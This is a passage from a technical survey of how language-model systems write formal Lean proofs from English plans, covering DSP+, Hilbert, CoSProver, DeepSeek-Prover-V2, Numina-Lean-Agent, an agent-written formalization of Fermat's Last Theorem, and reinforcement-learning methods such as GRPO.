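The argument rules out memorized formal proofs but not memorized English ones. The flawed drafts are evidence against simple copying, because published solutions are rarely nonsense, but a model that had partly memorized a solution would also make mistakes. Comparing results on the 68 specially written problems and the 160 competition problems, which Jiang and colleagues describe as equally difficult, would test for memorization more directly. That test would still be imperfect, because a new problem can have an old solution, as the one about Bernoulli's inequality does.

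### Stronger models, less need for a draft

DSP did not transfer well to Lean at first. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, cite two Lean versions that solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, even with newer language models. They blame the last stage, because Lean's general search tactic, Aesop, is weaker than Sledgehammer. Their own version, DSP+, uses existing models without further training and changes every stage:

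- QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, writes the draft from the Lean statement alone. DSP+ discards the long reasoning and keeps a short list of steps, each consisting of a single equation.
- DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model that also wrote subgoals for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, turns the list into a sketch. For each subgoal, it names the earlier facts that the proof should need. If Lean rejects a line, a program removes it or replaces it with `sorry`, so that one bad line doesn't ruin the sketch.
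- BFS-Prover suggests tactics for the open subgoals, and Aesop searches through these and the standard ones.

DSP+ solved 79.5% of the miniF2F test set with 1,024 attempts per problem, and 80.7% when DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote the drafts. Six combinations of models together solved 83.6%. DSP+ also solved 24 of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench.

The draft contributed little to these scores. With 128 attempts, DSP+ solved 181 of the 244 miniF2F problems, and the reported figures imply that it solved 175 without a draft. Replacing BFS-Prover with standard tactics reduced the success rate far more, from 74.2% to 47.5%. As in the original DSP, the model that wrote the sketches could work out much of the mathematics itself.

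Human solutions no longer helped either. Cao and colleagues gave them to the models that wrote the drafts and sketches and saw no overall improvement, probably because reasoning models could by then solve most high-school problems unaided and write solutions better suited to the next stage than human ones.

On harder problems, a bad draft can still ruin the attempt. In one olympiad problem, a function f from the positive integers to themselves satisfies f(n + 1) > f(f(n)) for every n, and the task is to prove that f(n) = n. QwQ's draft begins by asserting f(1) = 1 without justification and builds an induction on it. Cao and colleagues say that DSP+ struggles to recover from such a draft because the later stages translate and execute it faithfully. In the 2022 audit, Codex could correct a draft by moving the start of an induction from 1 to 0, but the argument missing here is a large part of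 the problem.

The drafts also helped expose errors in formal statements. Cao and colleagues examined the subgoals that DSP+ had failed to prove and found eight miniF2F problems with faulty formal statements. In one of them, the equation log₂(log₁₆ n) = log₄(log₄ n) should imply that the digits of n add up to 13. The intended solution is n = 256. The sketch followed the draft's conventional argument and split the logarithm of a quotient into a difference, which requires log₄ n to be nonzero. In ordinary mathematics this is implicit in the equation, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Lean, however, defines it as zero, so n = 1 also satisfies the equation, which makes the theorem false and the subgoal impossible to prove.

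### Drafting again for each subgoal

DSP+ splits a theorem only once, so a single subgoal that is too hard can sink the whole attempt. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, avoid this by repeating the process on whatever remains unproved:

1. A specialised prover makes four attempts at the theorem.
2. If they fail, a general chat model searches mathlib for useful theorems, writes a detailed informal proof, and turns it into a Lean sketch.
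3. The chat model rewrites each subgoal as a separate theorem, and the specialised prover makes four attempts at each.
4. The chat model examines the subgoals that are still open. If one is false or badly stated, it revises the sketch. Otherwise it tries to write a short Lean proof, usually no longer than 30 lines.
5. Any subgoal that survives goes back to the second step, up to five levels deep.

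With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the chat model and Goedel-Prover-V2 as the specialised prover, Hilbert solved 99.2% of the miniF2F test set, all but two problems. It also solved 462 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a record that Aleph later broke.

Hilbert's score on PutnamBench depended heavily on the choice of chat model. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, replaced Gemini and everything else stayed the same, Hilbert solved only 88 problems, compared with 86 of 644 for Goedel-Prover-V2 alone. On miniF2F, by contrast, replacing Goedel-Prover-V2 with a much smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lowered Hilbert's score by less than a percentage point, to 98.4%.

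This is strong evidence that a general model's mathematical ability can matter more than a specialised prover's. It is weaker evidence that the English drafts themselves help, because Gemini also wrote the sketches, judged the subgoals, repaired errors and proved some subgoals, and the comparison changes all of these at once.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) divides formal reasoning into the separate skills of autoformalization, sketching and proving. Its sketches state the subgoals as separate lemmas, each closed with `sorry`, and then give a complete proof of the theorem from those lemmas. A program checks that the sketch leaves the original statement unchanged.

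### A chain of proof states

DSP keeps the main claims of an informal proof and leaves the details to automation. In *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to follow the informal proof more closely. They observe that an English proof mostly lists what has been established so far, while a Lean proof lists the tactics that establish it. The English sentences therefore correspond better to Lean's proof states than to its tactics. Their system, CoSProver, first translates the English proof into a series of states and then looks for tactics that lead from each state to the next.

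One of their examples is the theorem that x⁵ never equals y² + 4 for integers x and y. The informal proof looks at remainders after division by 11. A fifth power leaves 0, 1 or 10, while y² + 4 leaves 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9, so the two can't be equal. In the chain, the second state adds the fact about x⁵ to the initial state, the third adds the fact about y, and the last has no goals left. The key idea is the choice of 11, which carries over from the English proof to the states much as 5/28 did in the DSP example.

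To train a model to write such chains, Wang and colleagues extracted the states from existing Lean proofs and had GPT-4o write matching informal proofs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs. For each step of a new chain, CoSProver first tries eight standard tactics. If these fail, it prompts DeepSeek-R1 for tactics and sends back any error messages for another attempt. If DeepSeek-R1 still can't reach the next state, it may skip the rest of the chain and try to finish the proof directly.

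CoSProver solved 69.2% of the miniF2F test problems, though Wang and colleagues left out 17 of the 244 because of incompatible Lean versions. DSP+ had scored higher six months earlier, but on a slightly different set of problems and with different models.

In their control experiments, giving DeepSeek-R1 an informal proof didn't help when it had to translate the whole proof into Lean at once. With 32 calls to the model per problem, it solved 35.2% of problems when it wrote Lean proofs directly and 34.8% when it translated the informal proof. With 64 calls, the figures were 40.5% and 38.7%.

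The intermediate states seem to make the solution more useful, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Direct generation reached 45.8% with 192 calls, the most that Wang and colleagues tested. CoSProver can use 20 chains of up to 15 steps each, with up to 32 tries per step, for a maximum of 9,600 tries. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because each step gets at most 32 tries, but some of the gain may come from making more attempts.

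### Keeping the argument or only the theorem

CoSProver also benefits from revising the informal proofs before it translates them. Language models rewrote the proofs to suit Lean, and the researchers corrected some by hand. With the original proofs and almost the same budget, CoSProver solved 62.1%, about seven points less.

Sometimes this removes the human idea altogether. One problem gives three natural numbers a, m and c with a + m + c = 12 and asks for a proof that amc + am + mc + ac ≤ 112. The published solution rewrites the left side as (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13. The three factors add up to 15, so their product is largest when each is 5, which gives 125 − 13 = 112. The version for Lean replaces this argument with a valid proof that tries every value from 0 to 12 for each variable. Checking all 2,197 combinations would be tedious for a person but is easy for Lean.

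This result is good enough for someone who only wants to know that the theorem is true, but not for a mathematician who wants to check her own argument, because the checker has accepted a different one. The eight drafts that Codex corrected raise the same problem, since nothing in the formal proofs showed that the originals were wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes several ways to measure whether a translation is faithful. Some compare the meaning of individual steps or how later claims depend on earlier ones. Others insert invalid steps and test whether the system silently repairs them.

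Systems for formalizing research are meant to formalize the informal proof as well as the theorem. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its agent to use the supplied proof as a guide and follow its structure where possible. The agent must first write the theorem in Lean with `sorry` as its proof and compile it, since work on the proof is wasted if the statement isn't valid. If the input contains a theorem but no informal proof, the agent must stop after formalizing the statement.

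## General chat models that plan the proof and write its subgoals

AIProver's agent works from a supplied informal proof. Other systems start with only the theorem and have a general chat model plan the proof. In 2025, general models could solve many problems in English but were poor at writing long proofs in Lean. Varambally and colleagues cite a human-checked study in which general reasoning models solved about 83% of PutnamBench problems in English, when the best public prover had formal proofs for only 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself proved 49.1% of the miniF2F test problems, even with 16,384 attempts. Researchers therefore had a general model choose the steps and a specialised prover prove them.

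### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 splits a theorem

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) use DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model with 671 billion parameters, to plan the proof and write its subgoals. They combine it with a specialised prover that has 7 billion parameters.

1. DeepSeek-V3 receives a theorem in Lean. It analyses the problem in English, breaks the proof into steps, and writes each step as a `have` statement ending in `sorry`. The prompt tells it to leave out the details, because general models struggle with complete Lean proofs.
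2. The pipeline turns each `have` statement into a separate lemma.
3. The 7B prover searches for a proof of each lemma.
4. If it proves all of them, the pipeline combines the pieces into a complete proof of the original theorem.

Suppose the theorem is that a⁴ + b⁴ is at least 2 whenever the real numbers a and b add up to 2. A chat model might reason that a² + b² must be at least 2, so its square must be at least 4, and that a⁴ + b⁴ is never less than half that square. In this made-up sketch, the first two steps are subgoals and the last line completes the argument:

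```lean
theorem fourth_powers (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : 2 ≤ a ^ 4 + b ^ 4 := by
  have h₁ : 2 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 4 ≤ (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) ^ 2 := by sorry
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a ^ 2 - b ^ 2)]
```

The pipeline can turn the second subgoal into either of these lemmas:

```lean
theorem step_two_alone (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) :
    4 ≤ (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) ^ 2 := by sorry

theorem step_two_with_step_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2)
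    (h₁ : 2 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) : 4 ≤ (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) ^ 2 := by sorry
```

With `h₁` as a premise, the prover only has to square both sides of an inequality and doesn't have to rediscover the first step. The pipeline uses the version with premises to prove the whole theorem, and both versions to train the prover.

The original theorem doesn't mention a² + b². The chat model decided to go through that expression, so the 7B prover receives a statement that already contains the main idea. Neither lemma contains any English, and someone who looked only at the prover's inputs and outputs, which are all formal text, could easily conclude that no knowledge from human writing was involved.

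Once DeepSeek-V3 had split the problems, the 7B prover could solve hundreds that it had failed to solve whole. Ren and colleagues used these proofs to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In total, DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B prover solved 220 of the 244 problems (90.2%) in the validation half of miniF2F, including 127 of the 130 from the MATH dataset but only 10 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

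However, the 90.2% comes from validation problems that were part of the prover's training curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult problems. Ren and colleagues counted the proofs found throughout this training, as the prover learned from its successes, including proofs of subgoals from the same problems. They reserved the other half of miniF2F for testing but report no score on it for the two-model pipeline. The finished DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 217 of those 244 test problems, so what it learned this way evidently carried over to new problems.

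### False, hard and unstatable subgoals

Lean accepts a sketch if the theorem follows from the subgoals, whether or not the subgoals are true. In the example above, a chat model could add the subgoal 1 ≤ a² and the sketch would still compile. The subgoal is false when a = 0 and b = 2, so the prover would waste every attempt on it.

Some subgoals are true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean. Varambally and colleagues, whose system Hilbert also splits theorems this way, often found missing assumptions and problems with natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives or fractions, so 2 − 5 and 1/3 both equal 0. Hilbert therefore prompts the chat model not to subtract or divide natural numbers in a subgoal unless the theorem requires it. Hilbert tries the specialised prover on a subgoal before asking the chat model whether the subgoal is true. The prover takes less compute, and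 a proof shows that the subgoal is true, whereas the chat model's judgement can be wrong.

A subgoal can also be true but as hard as the original theorem. Ren and colleagues print an example from the finished DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes its own plans. The problem, from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns integers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The task is to show that (p, q, r) must be (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The English plan calls the quotient k and bounds it:

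k < pqr / ((p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1)) ≤ 2 · 3/2 · 4/3 = 4.

It then works through k = 1, 2 and 3. But the sketch that follows leaves out both k and the idea of the proof. Its only subgoals are p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4, and the theorem itself.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could still use the plan because it had the English text when it wrote the complete proof, which does introduce k and split into three cases. A separate prover given only the four lemmas would have had to solve the original problem with three easy facts to help. Passing only formal statements between models can therefore lose a good plan.

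Other plans can't be written as subgoals because Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions. For example, a model can't state a theorem about the Jacobian of a curve, an object from algebraic geometry, until someone has defined Jacobians in a suitable form. When Ren and colleagues translated 15 problems from the AIME competition into Lean, they avoided a milder version of this difficulty by leaving out geometry, combinatorics and counting problems, which can be cumbersome to state. Anyone formalizing research mathematics has to write the missing definitions first.

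### Hilbert and Seed-Prover

Hilbert, developed at UC San Diego and Apple, splits hard subgoals into smaller ones. On the miniF2F test problems, its specialised prover alone solved about 75% in four attempts, and the whole system solved 98.4% with two levels of splitting. Before proving any subgoal, Hilbert uses Lean to check that the subgoals together imply the original theorem, so that only the subgoals remain to be proved.

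One of its successes comes from a 2002 AMC competition. A positive integer n makes 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n an integer, and the task is to prove that n = 42. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had failed on this problem after more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert's chat model split it into four subgoals, which together give a short argument:

- The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n).
- Since the sum is an integer, 42n divides 41n + 42.
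- If 41n + 42 = k · 42n for a natural number k, then k = 1. (k can't be 0, and k ≥ 2 would require 43n ≤ 42.)
- The particular quotient in this problem is therefore 1, which gives n = 42.

The chat model supplied a plan that a good high-school student might find. The specialised prover then filled in the details, producing a great deal of Lean that few students could write. Much of the finished proof converts between natural numbers, integers and fractions, steps that can be left out of the English argument.

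Hilbert also uses English to find lemmas. The chat model writes up to five search queries in ordinary language, such as "associativity of addition". A search engine compares each query with English descriptions of mathlib's formal theorems and returns the five closest matches. The chat model then chooses among them.

Hilbert scored much higher on PutnamBench with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with gpt-oss-120b, but some of that advantage may come from more search. Varambally and colleagues obtained the Gemini score with several retries per problem and did not track the computation used. In later runs with one attempt per problem, successful searches used an average of 24.4 million tokens with Gemini and 2.0 million with gpt-oss-120b, though Gemini also solved harder problems, which take longer.

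ByteDance's Seed-Prover instead relies on a specially trained prover. The first version did slightly better than Hilbert on miniF2F but much worse on PutnamBench, where it solved 331 of 657 problems. According to *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ByteDance trained the next version, Seed-Prover 1.5, through large-scale reinforcement learning in which the prover repeatedly calls Lean and related tools. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. A specialised prover could therefore compete with systems built around general models if its developers were willing to pay for the training.

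### A coding agent as the prover

Liu and colleagues did no training at all. Numina-Lean-Agent is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying model. The agent writes Lean as it would write any other code, and decides for itself when to use each of these tools:

- **Lean.** The agent can inspect the current goal, read error messages, compile fragments of code and try several tactics at the same point in a proof.
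- **Library search.** A tool called LeanDex takes a query in English and looks for relevant theorems and definitions in mathlib and other Lean packages.
- **An informal prover.** One copy of Gemini 3 Pro writes a solution in English and another checks it. If the checker finds an error, the writer revises the solution, for up to 20 rounds. The agent receives the solution only if it passes three separate checks.
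- **A discussion partner.** When the agent is stuck, it can ask another language model for ideas, such as a different lemma or a new line of attack.

Liu and colleagues tested it on the 2025 Putnam competition, with internet search disabled. They gave it the formal statements used for Seed-Prover 1.5 and a budget of roughly $50 for most problems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 shortly before the competition, so its training data is unlikely to include the solutions.

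| Configuration | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Without the informal prover | 4 of 12 |
| With the informal prover | 11 of 12 |
| With the informal prover and sub-agents | 12 of 12 |

The gain from 4 to 11 is much larger than the gain from drafts in DSP. These problems are harder than most of miniF2F, so a plan probably helps more. The informal prover also adds a second strong model, with its own knowledge and many more rounds of computation. Separating these effects would require a test in which Claude writes and checks its own English solutions with the same budget. The sample also has only 12 problems.

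Liu and colleagues compared having the informal prover repeatedly revise its solution with having it write a fresh one each round. On problem B4, the agent completed the formal proof after five rounds with revision, but had still failed after ten with fresh solutions.

The last problem, A5, required a proof that alternating permutations, which go up and down in turn, are the most numerous of a certain kind. The agent kept getting stuck on this central claim, and Liu and colleagues suspected that its working text had become too long. They gave the claim to a separate sub-agent, along with an English hint from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. This produced a 3,263-line proof after 34 hours, on a budget of about $1,000.

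### From competition problems to research

Liu and colleagues also used the agent to formalize a recent paper on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of inequalities about integrals. One of the paper's two authors and a Lean expert worked with the agent. They organised the project around a blueprint, which lists the definitions, the intermediate lemmas and the dependencies between them. The agent could revise the blueprint whenever Lean's output exposed a mistake or a missing step. In under two weeks, the people and the agent wrote more than 8,000 lines of Lean, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own.

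The agent could also repair false subgoals. One lemma stated the inequality for a space of dimension zero, and the agent found that the lemma held only if a parameter β was zero. It added this assumption and continued. Such a repair is safe for an intermediate lemma, because any proof that uses the lemma must then establish β = 0. The same change to the main theorem would weaken the result, so a person would have to approve it. The main theorem in Liu and colleagues' paper excludes dimension zero.

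In another case, the agent failed completely because of a type conversion, not the mathematics. Lean treats real numbers and non-negative real numbers as different types, and the agent could not convert between them mid-proof. It succeeded once the workflow handled the conversions in advance. Informal mathematics rarely mentions this distinction, so an English plan helps little with it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

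In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, all using an internal research model that Anthropic calls general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The DeepSeek-V3 pipeline and Hilbert both paired a general model with a specialised prover, but here the general model wrote the definitions, subgoals and proofs, about 13 million lines of Lean in total. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, says that the result "hardly caused a stir", and that people no longer need to write Lean themselves, just as they no longer need to write Python.

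The agents took their overall plan from a published account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles completed with Taylor's help in the 1990s. A solution to Fermat's equation would produce an unusual elliptic curve, called the Frey curve. Wiles's argument links every curve of this type to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Ken Ribet then shows that the form for the Frey curve would have to belong to a family that has no members. Each step depends on a large amount of other mathematics.

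The agents had to break this outline into statements small enough to prove, and the final proof contains 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the goal, but they set some priorities, for example by telling the agents to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. It keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which, so agents can choose different open statements and work on them in parallel. Each statement also has an English description, which helps agents find and reuse existing results. Earlier attempts had a good plan and a strong model but not the platform. They failed because the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated one another's work, as DAPLab's *Prove2Me*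 (2026) explains. Those attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

False and overly hard subgoals appeared here too. Before an agent started on a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that the suggested proof relied on Ribet's theorem, which the project had rated as months of work. The second agent found a shortcut for the Frey curve, but not for the more general curves that the lemma covered. Lean can't estimate how hard a true statement will be to prove, so the agent needed to know how the theorems of this field depend on each other to notice the problem.

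Some of that knowledge came from memory. On the fifth day, an agent tried to work out why the prime 5 needs special care in one part of Wiles's argument. It mentioned a numbered proposition in Wiles's paper and a lemma in the account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, but was unsure of their exact conditions. It then reconstructed an argument that the step is safe. Anthropic says it has not independently checked the mathematics in these excerpts, though Lean checked the final proof. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matches mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

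The agents also reused formal work, building on mathlib and adapting 106 files from two human projects, including an Imperial College London effort to formalize the same theorem. These files are a small share of the finished proof, but they gave the agents a starting point. The proof's opening reduction follows the Imperial project's blueprint.

The run is very strong evidence that a general model can formalize a long and difficult known proof, but not that it could have found the proof, or even a good plan for it, without the literature. The method seems to work on a smaller budget too. In a later experiment, Anthropic's researchers used Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

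### Human text available during the search

The table lists the human-written text and model-written English that four of these systems can use during proof search. It omits Seed-Prover because the comparisons above do not describe the English text it uses.

| Source | DeepSeek-V3 pipeline | Hilbert | Numina-Lean-Agent | Fermat project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | DeepSeek-V3 and a 7B prover | Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised prover | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | A general Claude research model |
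| English problem statement | Not described for the pipeline; included as a comment in the finished prover's example prompts | Starts from Lean; one repair prompt has a place for the English | Starts from Lean on Putnam problems | A description of every theorem on the platform |
| Retrieved lemmas | No search described | Mathlib, searched in English | Mathlib and other packages, searched in English | Mathlib, earlier human projects and the agents' own theorems |
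| Informal solutions | Written by DeepSeek-V3 | Written by Gemini | Written and checked by Gemini, with hints from other models | A published proof |
| Web or literature | None described | None described | Web search off for Putnam; a research paper for Brascamp–Lieb | Published literature; the announcement does not mention web access |

Developers can remove most of these sources fairly easily by deleting the English statement, disabling the library search, or cutting off the internet, as Liu and colleagues did. They can't remove what a general model has already learned, because that knowledge is in the same weights the model uses to write the plan. In the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline, which has no search tool, almost all the human knowledge behind a new plan comes from those weights.

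## Training a prover to reason in English before it writes Lean

The pipelines built around general chat models need to run one for every new theorem. Developers can instead use a chat model during training to write English reasoning for worked examples, then fine-tune a prover on those examples. The resulting prover is a single model that reads a Lean statement, reasons in English and then writes a Lean proof. It runs without the chat model but retains patterns of reasoning learned from it.

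### Thoughts written after the fact

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, built an early prover of this kind. It works one tactic at a time. An ordinary step-by-step prover reads a proof state s and chooses a tactic a with probability π(a | s). Lean-STaR first writes a thought t, usually a sentence or two of English, and then chooses a tactic that depends on both the state and the thought. The overall probability of a tactic is a sum over all the thoughts that could come before it:

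π(a | s) = Σₜ π(a | t, s) · π(t | s).

To train this model, Lin and colleagues needed examples that contained a state, a thought and a tactic, but Mathlib contains only the states and tactics. GPT-4 did poorly at producing the right reasoning from the state alone, so the researchers also gave it the correct tactic and had it write reasoning that would lead there. They instructed it to start from the goal, keep to about two sentences, and not mention the tactic or any lemmas named in it.

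In one example, the goal is to show that "n and a are not both nonzero" is equivalent to "n = 0 or a = 0". The human tactic calls Lean's simplifier with three lemmas. GPT-4's thought explains that the negation of "P and Q" is equivalent to "not P or not Q". This is a good reason for the step, but it doesn't show how anyone found it, because GPT-4 already had the answer and was instructed to hide that.

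Lin and colleagues collected 52,438 thoughts from 17,256 proofs and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model then made 32 attempts at each training theorem, and the researchers used the thoughts and tactics from proofs that Lean accepted for further training. They did this twice, so the later examples contained thoughts that the model had written.

On miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, the score rose from 29.5% without thoughts to 32.8% after training on GPT-4's thoughts and 34.8% after the two rounds of practice. A control model that practised without thoughts reached 30.7%, about eight problems fewer than Lean-STaR's 34.0% after one round. Some of that difference may come from GPT-4's explanations of mathlib proofs, which the control model was not trained on, rather than from writing a thought before each step.

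The thoughts also interfered with best-first search, where the model trained on GPT-4's thoughts solved only 25.4% of the problems, compared with 30.7% for the model without thoughts. Lin and colleagues blame the score that ranks the branches, which is the average log probability of the generated tokens. When most of those tokens are English, the score may depend more on how predictable the wording is than on the quality of the step. They switched to sampling many separate attempts.

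DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, also from 2024, wrote its English reasoning as comments inside the Lean proof, where Lean ignores it. Ren and colleagues note that it used one prompt for proofs with reasoning and another for proofs without, and they kept this arrangement in DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to plan

In the subgoal pipeline, DeepSeek-V3 plans the proof and a 7B prover fills in the details. Ren and colleagues used the pipeline's output to train one model that does both:

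1. They first trained a prover to write Lean without any reasoning. They used expert iteration, in which the prover trains on its own correct proofs, and each round concentrated on the problems that were still unsolved. Leaving out the English made each round much faster.
2. They then looked for problems that the 7B prover could not solve whole but whose subgoals it had all proved. For each one, they assembled the complete proof from the pieces and appended it to the reasoning in which DeepSeek-V3 had planned it. This produced hundreds of cold-start examples, which begin in English and end in a Lean proof.
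3. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model with 671 billion parameters, on the Lean-only proofs and the cold-start examples together.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its reasoning and a proof, and received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it did not.
5. Finally, they trained a 7B model on attempts that the large model had produced during reinforcement learning. This is called distillation. The small model then went through the same reinforcement learning itself.

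Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If the model never writes a plan before its proof, training can't reward it for planning well. The cold-start examples teach it to write a plan first, and in particular show how an English analysis turns into a series of `have` statements.

A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model of this size much new mathematics, and they probably don't need to. The large prover and DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that wrote its first reasoning, were both built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they share the same pretraining. Without the cold-start data, the prover would lose a style of working but still have most of its world knowledge.

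Ren and colleagues instead built the 7B version from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, extending its context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens to make room for long reasoning. They trained it on proof attempts from a larger, more knowledgeable model, so mathematical knowledge could pass to the smaller model as text.

### Turning a verdict into a change in the weights

Lean accepts or rejects a whole attempt, but the model writes that attempt one token at a time, often for thousands of tokens. Ren and colleagues use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train the model on these whole-attempt results. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward, so that the model can learn from results that are better or worse than predicted. GRPO needs no second network because it samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and compares each one with the rest.

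If the G attempts in a group earn rewards R₁, …, R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

where std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses groups of 32. If Lean accepts 8 of the 32 proofs, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If Lean accepts only one proof, that attempt has an advantage of about 5.57 and the others about −0.18. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, there is no difference to learn from, so Ren and colleagues chose problems that were hard for the fine-tuned model but still within its reach.

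The algorithm then adjusts the probability of each token. Let r be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. Training tries to increase the average, over the tokens, of

min(r · Aᵢ, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ).

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Making a token in a successful attempt more likely therefore improves the objective only until r reaches 1 + ε, and making a token in a failed attempt less likely improves it only until r falls to 1 − ε. This limits how much one batch of proofs can change the model.

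*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sets separate limits for increases and decreases in r, and lets r range from 0.8 to 1.28. DAPO also skips groups in which every attempt has the same result. Other versions of GRPO average over the tokens differently or add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.

Aᵢ has the same value for every token of an attempt, so an early English sentence gets as much credit as the tactic that closes the last goal.

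### The consistency reward

During reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues noticed that the Lean proofs often didn't follow the plans written before them. The reasoning would split the theorem into certain lemmas, but the proof would have a different structure.

For the earlier theorem that a⁴ + b⁴ is at least 2 when a + b = 2, a model might plan to prove first that a² + b² is at least 2 and then that (a² + b²)² is at least 4. It might then ignore both steps and prove the theorem with a single call to `nlinarith`. If Lean accepts this proof, the attempt gets a reward of 1, and training makes the unused plan more likely along with the proof.

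Ren and colleagues therefore added a consistency reward early in training that penalised proofs for leaving out any of the planned lemmas. To avoid the penalty, the proof in this example would have had to include both intermediate inequalities as `have` statements. They report that the reward made proofs more accurate, especially for theorems that need many steps, which suggests that the model had been discarding useful plans.

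The consistency reward only compares formal statements with each other, so a proof can satisfy it without using the English part of the plan. For example, in the 1992 olympiad problem about p, q and r, any valid proof that included the sketch's four lemmas would have passed, whether or not it used the quotient k from the English plan.

### Reconstructing the thinking behind finished proofs

DeepSeek-V3 wrote its plans before any proof existed. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a prover whose first training examples were written from finished proofs. Its developers took formal proofs and matching informal ones, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general chat model from Anthropic, write the thinking that might have connected the two. This produced about 20,000 blocks of thinking, in which English alternates with fragments of Lean, and the developers used them to train Alibaba's general model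 Qwen2.5-72B.

This is close to what GPT-4 did for Lean-STaR, but for whole proofs. Its main advantage is that it can produce more examples, because Kimina's method can use any proof that somebody has already written. DeepSeek's method yields an example only if the chat model finds a workable plan and the small prover can complete every part. The drawback of Kimina's method is that an explanation written from the answer can leave out the search. For the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, it might simply introduce the square of a − 5/28, because that square is in the finished proof. A model trained on such text may learn how solutions look without learning how to find one. DeepSeek's examples at least contain a plan that led to the proof, although they too leave out the plans that failed.

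Kimina's developers also mixed in informal mathematical thinking from Kimi k1.5, a general reasoning model from Moonshot AI. Without it, the prover's reflections on its own work during reinforcement learning were often repetitive and meaningless.

The reinforcement learning was similar to DeepSeek's, with eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems and a reward of 1 or 0. A rule with a 60% threshold linked the thinking to the final Lean code. Both teams therefore found they needed an extra mechanism to keep the reasoning connected to the proof.

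### Provers that learn from other provers

Once strong reasoning provers were public, other developers could copy their reasoning and no longer had to start with a chat model. For *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on a large set of theorems and fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3, another general model from Alibaba, on the results. The large DeepSeek prover and the new models then produced examples of self-correction, in which a model receives a failed proof with Lean's error messages and tries to repair it. In later rounds, Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from its own successful attempts.

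With 32 samples per problem, the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 84.6% of miniF2F, compared with 82.4% for its teacher, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The copied reasoning therefore explains only part of the smaller model's strength. Qwen3's pretraining, the later practice and a better choice of problems could all have contributed.

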